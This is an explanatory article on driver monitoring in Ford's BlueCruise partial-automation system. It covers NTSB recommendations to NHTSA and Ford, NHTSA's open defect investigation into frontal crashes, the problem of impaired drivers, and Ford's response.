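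Ratings can push carmakers to improve without a law, but they are only as reliable as the tests behind them. The IIHS and Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, though they disagreed about some of the vehicles they both rated. A buyer could reasonably have taken a good rating as evidence that the monitoring worked.

In the United States, the NTSB has been asking for a driver monitoring standard since 2020, when it recommended that NHTSA develop one with SAE International, an engineering standards organization. In 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA could develop a standard alone. NHTSA presented some early research results that November.

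In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The systems would have to warn drivers about repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at objects in front of it, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles and asked the Department of Transportation for broader guidelines on partial automation. It requested replies within 90 days but cannot force anyone to comply. The request to Ford leaves out cars already on the road, even though it seems a software update could change the reset rule.

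NHTSA can act on a defect without a new standard. It opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and moved it to a more advanced stage in January 2025. By that June, NHTSA (2025) knew of four frontal collisions, two of them fatal. The investigation was still open in April 2026, according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026).

A camera that checks only for distraction would also fail to stop a drunk driver who faced the road. NHTSA missed a legal deadline for requiring new cars to have technology that detects impairment. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Funk that people are buying driver assistance so they can drive home drunk, though he gave no figures.

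Ford told CarPro that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes, and that the NTSB had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Alcohol does not explain the behaviour of the Ford driver in San Antonio, who showed no signs of intoxication, although the driver of the stopped Honda was drunk. The lack of a defect is not very reassuring either, because the timer reset as Ford had designed it to, and the NTSB criticised the design.
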